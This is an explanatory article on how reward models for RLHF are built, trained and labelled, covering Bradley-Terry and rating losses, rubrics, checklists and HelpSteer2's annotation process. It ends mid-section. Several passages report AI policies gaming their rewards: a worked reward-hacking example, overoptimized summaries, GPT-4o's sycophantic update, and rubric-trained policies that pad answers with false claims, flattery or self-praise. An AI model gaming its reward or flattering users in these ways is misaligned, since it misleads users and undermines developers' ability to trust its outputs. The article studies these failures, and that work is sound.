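# Creativity, truthfulness and executability as targets for a learned reward model

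## How a reward model turns human judgments into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A second model, called the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how highly people would score that answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

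*Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer that the AI company Hugging Face published in December 2022, begins with three attributes that a developer might want training to increase. A story should be creative, an informative text truthful, and a code snippet executable, meaning that it runs. Ordinary pretraining targets none of these. It teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and a false sentence or a broken function can be easy to predict. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE only compare a text with a reference text by simple rules. The explainer says that writing a loss function (the formula whose value training reduces) for such attributes "seems intractable", and it proposes using human feedback instead.

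This claim was too strong for executability even in 2022, since a computer can run a snippet and detect whether it crashes. But nobody has a formula for a good story, and a formula for checking whether a text is true would have to include the relevant facts.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training, the *policy*. A round of RLHF takes the policy through four steps.

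1. Developers collect prompts and sample two or more answers to each from the starting policy, which has usually had some training on well-written example answers already.
2. Annotators, people whom the developers pay or ask to judge answers, compare the answers to a prompt or rate them one by one. Each recorded judgment is a label. Hugging Face put the usual quantity in 2022 at around 50,000 labels.
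3. Developers fit the reward model. They typically take a language model, give it a new final layer that outputs one number, and adjust it until its numbers agree with the labels as well as they can.
4. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

No person reads the answers in the last step. That is why the method is affordable, and also why errors in the reward model matter so much: the policy may produce answers unlike any that an annotator ever saw. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

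$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts *x* and the policy's answers *y*. The second term penalizes the policy π for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Hugging Face warns that without the penalty, the policy can start producing gibberish that the reward model happens to score highly.

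### Learning from comparisons

Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons between answers. People who score answers in isolation use the scale differently, so their scores aren't comparable, but they may still agree about which of two answers is better. Developers then have to convert judgments like "A is better than B" into a score for each answer.

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

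$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.8 and answer B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1, so the formula implies a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then adjusts the two scores to reduce the loss, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B.

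The gap between two responses' scores therefore reflects how consistently annotators prefer one to the other. If 73 of every 100 annotators would pick A, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B. A trivial improvement that nearly everyone notices will produce a wide gap, while a large improvement that only experts can detect may produce almost none, which is awkward when the target is truthfulness.

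The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.8 and 100.8 would fit the label equally well. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced a public NVIDIA dataset of human ratings, explains that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes none of the predicted preferences, so a score of 4 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer than a score of 2 on another. The labels also don't establish that an answer is true. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than its rival. An annotator who must choose between two false answers still picks one, and that choice enters the loss like any other.

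### Learning from ratings

The alternative is regression, in which annotators rate each answer on a fixed scale and the reward model learns to predict the rating. A common loss is the squared error, so if an annotator gives an answer 3 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. A regression model can also have several outputs. The one in *HelpSteer2* predicts a value from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its scores mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, and because verbosity has its own output, the model can score an answer's length separately from its quality. Before training can use these scores, the developer needs a combining rule, a formula that turns them into one reward.

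Separate attribute scores let a developer see what a reward model is rewarding, but evidence from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) suggests that they do not improve accuracy on a test of overall quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared regression models with models trained on comparisons, using RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. The best regression model predicted only helpfulness and scored 92.7. The best comparison-trained model scored 93.0, a negligible difference. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the regression model did slightly better, at 93.7.

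### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what the developers built the reward to measure. It can happen even when the reward model predicts labels well, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. For one prompt, the starting policy produces only three answers. The first two appear 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. Suppose that the third answer scores 1 on the spurious feature and the other two score 0. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

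On the starting policy's own answers this reward model looks sound. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with true quality, because the bad case is so rare. The policy that maximizes the objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, so the effect of training is a short calculation:

| Price of drifting (λ) | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
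|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training with a strong penalty helps because it mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. If the penalty is weak, the policy converges on exploiting the flaw. The reward rises with each successive row of the table.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a stricter definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The proxy, which is the reward used in training, must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and training on the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The last row of the table meets both conditions. The definition excludes a policy whose quality still rises, but more slowly than its score. The paper also proves that a penalty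 for departing from the base policy can guarantee a lower bound on improvement in the true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. It recommends measuring that departure with something other than the usual KL divergence.

A developer probably can't avoid the problem altogether by designing the reward more carefully. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, across all possible randomized policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. So the practical issue is how far a developer can optimize against a given reward model before the answers get worse.

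In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained policies to varying degrees against a reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then deteriorated, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Yet the reward model was about as good a judge as one could reasonably expect. On one validation set, it agreed with labelers nearly as often as they agreed with each other, which was 66.9% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later measured the effect without the expense of human labels, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. Optimizing too far against the learned proxy lowered the gold score, both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

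Those were laboratory set-ups with older models, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a deployed product, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal was often a useful predictor, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but using it as a training target favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had changed several things at once, so the problem cannot be attributed to the clicks alone. Tests before launch had looked good, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

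Errors in a reward model don't always lead to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but they do no harm because they still rank the answers correctly. Errors do damage when they favour a particular behaviour. For example, a reward model that overrates a confident tone is dangerous because that tone is so easy to produce.

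A reward model can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking every answer correctly but still training the policy poorly. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, doesn't measure the distance between the scores. A model that gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but it gives the policy very little signal to learn from. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread over the policy's own likely answers. If the variance falls to a thousandth, that minimum time rises tenfold. Since the spread depends on the policy, a reward model that suits one policy may barely improve another. Accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers, which Lambert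 calls "a proxy for a proxy" in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, will not reveal this.

### Three kinds of attribute

A developer can catch a reward model's errors more easily for some attributes than for others, depending on what would settle a dispute about a label.

A program can test whether code is executable by running it. Programs can also check whether an answer meets a word limit or follows an instruction to write in lowercase. A program or procedure that checks an answer directly in this way is a *verifier*, and where one exists, a learned prediction of its result adds little. But a verifier may check less than the user wants. Code that runs may still do the wrong thing, and functional correctness, the stronger property of doing what the user asked, takes well-chosen tests to establish.

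An answer is truthful if what it says about the world is true, and judging this requires evidence. If two annotators disagree about the year of a treaty, at least one of them is mistaken, and a good source will show which. An annotator who doesn't check a source will record how plausible the answer sounded, and the reward model will learn to score plausibility.

Creativity means originality combined with value or fit to the task, and judging it depends on taste. Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different language model, and asks which is better. No test or archive can settle that question. Lambert says developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer", and two annotators who disagree about the goldfish poems may both be reporting their preferences accurately. Developers who average those labels are therefore deciding whose taste counts,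 not just reducing error as they would be with labels about the treaty.

A single prompt can involve creativity, truthfulness and executability. A request for a fourteen-line poem about the first Moon landing calls for creative writing, accurate history and a line count that code can check. When a person compares two responses to this request, one label covers all three attributes.

Training in 2025 and 2026 tends to use different sources of reward for different tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names three: human feedback, verifiable rewards (mostly for mathematics and code) and, for open-ended tasks, rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model applies to an answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases suit tasks that are easy to check, while for the rest the policy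 itself acts as a judge, with rubric-guided data and a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in several other production systems, such as GLM-5, whose criteria for chat and role-play include creativity.

Some evidence supports combining different kinds of scores. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine rubric scores, an overall score and code checks. Their ablations, which remove one part at a time, indicate that each part contributes something the others miss. Rubric scores can still be gamed, however. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on rubrics that judges preferred to the original model when they had the rubric, while judges without it preferred the original.

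## Choosing the attributes and writing the annotators' instructions

Before anyone labels an answer, the developer has to name the attributes that matter and tell annotators what the names mean. Five projects from 2022 and 2023 did this in very different ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces the NVIDIA dataset that preceded HelpSteer2 and compares it with two others, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the volunteer project Open Assistant. The fifth project, UltraFeedback, used the language model GPT-4 in place of human annotators.

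| Project | Attributes | Who judged, and how |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Helpful, truthful, harmless | About 40 contractors ranked the answers to each prompt |
| HH-RLHF | No separate attributes (the letters "HH" stand for helpful and harmless) | People chose the better of two answers |
| Open Assistant | Quality, creativity, humor | Volunteers rated each answer on a five-point scale |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | About 200 contractors rated each answer from 0 to 4 |
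| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 |

None of these lists includes both truth and creativity, and none includes executability. An Open Assistant volunteer could rate a story's creativity, but could record its historical errors only in the general quality rating. Annotators for InstructGPT and HelpSteer could record factual errors, but had no separate rating for creativity.

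NVIDIA deliberately left creativity out. Wang and colleagues argue that creativity and humor help in a story but add nothing to text classification and can do harm in formal business writing. They also cite correlations. In Open Assistant's data, creativity has a correlation of 0.34 with quality and humor one of −0.10, whereas in HelpSteer correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness. But these figures pool every kind of prompt, and most prompts don't ask for a story, so the correlation for creativity could be low even if it mattered a lot in stories. The figures are a reason to leave creativity off a list that must serve all prompts, but they are weak evidence about a list for stories. NVIDIA also trained a model to generate responses with a requested level of each attribute. By default the team requested the maximum for everything except creativity, humor and toxicity, which it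 set to zero.

The name of an attribute can also mislead. HelpSteer's "correctness" covers both factual accuracy and whether the answer did everything the prompt asked. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one answer just copies the passage's first sentence. The copied sentence isn't false, but the guidelines give the answer 1 out of 4 for correctness, presumably because most of the summary is missing. A reward model trained on this attribute learns a mixture of truthfulness and completeness, and a developer who wants only truthfulness can't recover it from the score.

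HH-RLHF avoids such problems of definition by giving no definitions. Wang and colleagues object that this leaves unclear what makes an answer helpful, so a model may learn that long answers are helpful. They also distrust ratings from GPT-4 when no person has validated them.

### InstructGPT's instructions

OpenAI published an excerpt from its instructions that explains each of the three attributes with examples. A helpful answer follows the user's intention. It answers the question that the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. A harmless answer doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions.

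A truthful answer "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". In the examples, an answer to a task like summarization must not add details that the input lacks, and answers to other tasks must not invent facts about the world or promote conspiracy theories. A vague answer can also mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the annotator should favor an answer that rejects the premise over one that calls the matter unclear.

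The attributes can conflict, and the excerpt has a rule for that. In most cases annotators should rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. They should make an exception only if three conditions all hold:

- one answer is much more helpful than the other;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task is not in a high-stakes domain, such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

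Suppose a user asks how to repot a fern. One answer gives complete steps but names the wrong native region for the plant, and the other is accurate but too brief to use. The exception applies, so the first answer ranks higher. If the user had asked about combining two medicines, a similar error would put the first answer below the second. When two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or record a tie if they can't tell. The instructions don't define "much more" or "slightly less". In borderline cases, annotators should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

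However, this excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluation. When the annotators labeled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities than the ones people used to judge the finished policy. Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", but that training for them would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. Risks vary by application, and a model that learns to refuse some requests may also refuse innocuous ones.

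As its training priorities would suggest, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But it was also more truthful, making things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information from the input, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators who put helpfulness first evidently still cared whether an answer was true, or found invented details unhelpful.

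A single instruction can have side effects. OpenAI told annotators to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators then favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

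An instruction also has little effect if the prompts never give annotators a reason to apply it. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. A developer who wants annotators to reward responses that correct false premises has to include prompts that contain them.

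### Why OpenAI measured truthfulness instead of honesty

OpenAI's stated goal was a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, but its instructions to annotators ask for "truthful" answers. An answer is honest if it matches what the model represents as true, and an annotator sees only the answer. Ouyang and colleagues call the model "a big black box" whose beliefs they can't infer. They therefore measured truthfulness instead, by how often the model invented details in tasks with a supplied text and by its answers to a set of questions called TruthfulQA. They concede that these tests capture only a small part of truthfulness.

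An answer can be honest without being truthful, or the reverse. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty. If it states that year, it is honest but untruthful. If the user mentions the right year and the model agrees only to please them, it is truthful but dishonest. An annotator with a good source will penalize the first answer and reward the second. Training on accurate truthfulness labels can therefore reward dishonesty. More often it will penalize dishonesty, because a model that knows the facts usually has to say something false to be dishonest about them.

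In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated truthfulness and honesty separately. But it read only the text of the answers, so it couldn't compare them with what the models that wrote them believed. Its honesty rating can at best measure whether the confidence an answer expresses matches GPT-4's own assessment of the facts.

### Criteria for a single pair of answers

A fixed list of attributes must either leave out creativity or apply it to prompts where it is irrelevant, such as tax questions. An alternative is to write new criteria for every prompt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of answers in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using language models to fill in five fields for each pair: the task category, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, the attributes a user would want in a good answer, and a guideline for choosing between the two. People who checked 500 of these records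 rated the desired attributes 4.52 out of 5 on average and the guidelines 4.03.

The researchers then tested whether this information improved human labels. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added pairs that people had labeled in one of three ways:

| What the annotators had | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
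| The five fields as well | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and language-model assistants | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7-point difference between the first two rows could be mostly noise. The 2.1-point gain from the full protocol is harder to explain as noise. That protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to check code by having a language model run it. Telling annotators what to look for seems to have helped less than giving them the means to check it.

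Liu and colleagues had annotators start with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair that an annotator couldn't decide on. This may not carry over to creativity.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, the developer can dispense with comparisons and score each answer directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The writing model received the question and a reference answer, and had to produce between 7 and 20 criteria that a reader could check without outside knowledge. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. A second model, the judge, then decided which criteria an answer met. One version of the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

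$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer *y* to prompt *x* meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. One essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 units over the first four hours. An answer that recommends 600 units but meets every other criterion loses 1.0 and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The instructions to the rubric writer say that an answer is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but the formula cannot express this rule, so the policy receives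 most of the reward for recommending a dangerous dose.

In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids fixed weights and produced the best results overall, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

Gunjal and colleagues report that this version improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on some HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

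| | No rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom left cell, the judge compared each answer directly with the reference, while in the bottom right cell the reference was used only to write the rubric. The difference between 32.0% and 31.7% is negligible, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than direct comparison with a reference. A rubric alone improves results about as much as a reference answer alone, and using both works better than using either. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, slightly below model-written rubrics based on a reference.

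Models can write useful rubrics if they have a good answer to work from, but without one they tend to leave out criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people and found that models working without examples captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria.

### Checklists and reward models compared

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extended the method to everyday requests. The researchers produced yes/no checklists for 130,000 instructions that users had given to chatbots. To write each checklist, a large model read several answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each requirement a weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every requirement, averaged over 25 attempts. If a program could check the requirement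 exactly, for instance by counting commas, the researchers averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They used the weighted average of these scores to decide which of two answers was better, and trained the policy directly on the resulting pairs.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing the better answer. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers satisfy the constraints in an instruction. AlpacaEval uses general requests and measures how often a judge prefers the answers over a GPT-4 model's.

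| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| Judge's overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 |
| Judge's scores on UltraFeedback's four attributes | 80.0 | 72.6 | 33.7 |
| Skywork reward model (2024) | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

The same judge produced the preferences in three of these rows, and only the criteria changed. Training made the policy slightly worse with no criteria, a little better with four fixed attributes, and better still with a separate checklist for each instruction. This is fairly direct evidence against using the same list of attributes for every instruction.

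The paper's title is an overstatement, however. The Skywork reward model won easily on AlpacaEval and still led 41.5 to 37.1 after a correction for answer length. Checklists are better at enforcing what an instruction explicitly asks for, while a learned reward model may be better at capturing qualities that users like but don't mention, probably including some of what makes writing good.

It also matters whether the writer of a checklist sees sample answers. In the same study, checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone tended to restate it, and they led to a FollowBench score of 72.8, compared with 75.3 for checklists written with sample answers. The experts who wrote the rubrics for *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,147 answer pairs, were not shown the answers, so that they wouldn't tailor the criteria to a particular pair. Both choices make sense, because sample answers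 help the writer of a training rubric anticipate how answers go wrong, while a rubric for testing must not favor a particular answer.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Early in the checklist experiments, policies began to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one requirement to every checklist, though the other criteria varied, and gave it the maximum weight. It said that the answer must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

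*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied such failures systematically and separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. To find the mistakes, the researchers had three stronger models recheck the criteria for which a policy had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical prompts, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, so a rubric writer should put one claim in each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini as their judge in both training and their main evaluation, so some of their reported gains may be mistaken credit.

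A stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics, and the reversal described earlier still happened. On medical prompts, the three models preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original model 78.4% of the time without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The researchers attribute this to what rubrics reward. In their data, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% required it to be correct or to avoid something. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were less imbalanced, at 76.1% to 22.5%. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by saying more, and the trained policy's answers were longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the judges were all language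 models. But the mechanism is plausible, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the errors it might contain. Other exploits listed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such as flattery and self-praise, also involve adding something to an answer.

Negative criteria are hard to write well, though adding them is the obvious remedy. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at anticipating the mistakes that matter. The wording may also have contributed. Their scoring formula rewards an answer for meeting a pitfall criterion, but the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

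### An example: a vivid story with accurate history

Suppose that a user asks for a vivid 400-word story, for twelve-year-olds, about the first night of the Great Fire of London, and wants the history to be accurate. The fire started in Thomas Farriner's bakery in Pudding Lane in the early hours of 2 September 1666, and a strong east wind spread it. It reached St Paul's Cathedral two days later. The developer has three answers:

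- Answer A follows an invented apprentice across the rooftops and gets the history right.
- Answer B is just as vivid, but St Paul's burns down on the first night.
- Answer C is an accurate summary of the night with a boy's name added.

Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of criteria under which every answer should be free of factual errors and hallucinations, complete, concise and useful in practice. Policies trained on it did worse than those trained on specific rubrics, and this request shows why. Answer C meets every criterion. A strict annotator might mark answer A down because the apprentice never existed, which would give it the same score as answer B. The list has no criterion for vividness, so neither A nor B would get credit for it.

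Instructions for this request could read as follows:

1. Accept invented characters, dialogue and feelings. Do not count them as errors.
2. Use a search engine to check every claim about a real person, place, date or event, and note each one that a reliable source contradicts.
3. Rate the history from 0 to 4. Give 4 if you found no errors, 2 if the errors leave the course of events intact, and 0 if the story changes what happened or when.
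4. Rate the storytelling from 0 to 4, ignoring errors of fact. Give 4 if specific sights, sounds and decisions put the reader in the scene, and 0 if the answer only summarizes events.
5. When you compare two answers, rank one with 0 for history below one with 2 or more. Otherwise choose the better story, and use the history rating to break ties.

Under these instructions, A ranks first, C second and B last. Step 5 is a judgment about this user, who wants children to learn something. If the fire were only a backdrop in the request, the developer might reasonably rank B above C.

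Turning the instructions into a rubric for a language-model judge takes more care. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two defects that could occur here, a missing criterion and one that is too vague. If no criterion covers the cathedral, answer B gets full marks for history. If a criterion requires only that the story mention the wind, a story with a west wind will pass.

The most natural criteria would also make the story worse. "States that the fire began on 2 September 1666" rewards a policy for reciting the date, but an apprentice running from a burning house has no reason to mention the year. A conditional criterion, such as "Any date in the story is correct", is better. But a story with no historical detail would satisfy every conditional criterion, so the rubric also needs one that requires some content, for example that a reader could tell which fire the story is about.

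## Collecting the labels and checking that they separate the attributes

After writing the instructions, the developer has to hire annotators, decide what each one will record, and check that the labels for different attributes measure different things. If annotators rate an answer highly on every scale because they like it, a form with five scales provides only one piece of information. Much of the public evidence on this comes from NVIDIA. According to Lambert, its HelpSteer projects had released the largest recent human preference datasets as of 2026.

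### Choosing how to collect

Ratings measure each attribute separately, but comparisons pick up smaller differences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated two answers and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer. The researchers also found that comparisons derived by subtracting one rating from the other made weaker training data for Bradley-Terry models.

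The order in which annotators read two answers can affect which one they prefer. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The answer they read last may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have happened to supply more of the second answers. A developer can rule out the latter by randomizing the order.

Assigning one annotator to each answer covers the most prompts for a given budget, but leaves no way to tell a considered judgment from a slip. The original HelpSteer did this for about 37,000 answers. HelpSteer2 used at least three annotators per answer and covered about 21,000. The same base model scored 66.1 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8 when trained on HelpSteer2. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its answers came from stronger models, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the extra annotators.

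General crowd workers are easier to hire in large numbers than specialists, but they can judge only what they understand. HelpSteer2's annotators had no expertise in programming, so the researchers filtered out prompts containing code and told annotators to skip any that remained. A reward model can learn almost nothing about executability from such a dataset. Lambert reports that buyers have to book specialist work weeks in advance in high-demand areas such as coding and mathematical reasoning.

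Developers can also ask annotators to justify their choices in writing, which takes time but allows an audit. The justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* averaged about 480 characters. A language model classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness and only 5.9% as discussing style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. This is weak evidence that style didn't sway the annotators, since an annotator persuaded by smooth prose will probably write that the answer is accurate. The justifications didn't help as training data. A model trained to write a justification and then choose an answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better answer.

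### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data company Scale AI. Each annotator rated two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, on all five attributes. Seeing both answers helps annotators calibrate their ratings, because if they find the second answer much better, they can make the ratings reflect that.

Three annotators rated each answer independently. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 annotators per answer. When an answer had five sets of ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed most.

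Annotators often disagreed at first, so NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the rules for edge cases, such as whether a coherence rating should consider earlier turns of the conversation. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, and it removed the work of annotators it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In total, they and Scale AI discarded about half of all the annotations.

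Some waste of this kind is normal. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the annotators deliver weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to throw out more of the early batches.

### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

HelpSteer2's researchers measured inter-annotator agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between two annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

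$$\kappa = 1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the two annotators' ratings of the same answer. Squaring makes a gap of 4 points count sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference when every rating by one annotator is paired with every rating by the other, regardless of which answers they rated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

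Suppose that two annotators rate four answers on two attributes:

| Attribute | First annotator | Second annotator | Observed | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Coherence | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.33 |

For both helpfulness and coherence, the annotators agree on two answers and differ by one point on the other two. Kappa is high for helpfulness because those ratings vary widely, so near-agreement is unlikely to be luck. It is negative for coherence because nearly all those ratings are 4, so two people could agree this well without reading the answers.

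Something similar seems to have happened in HelpSteer2. The table gives the kappas that *HelpSteer2* reports at three stages and the standard deviation of the final ratings.

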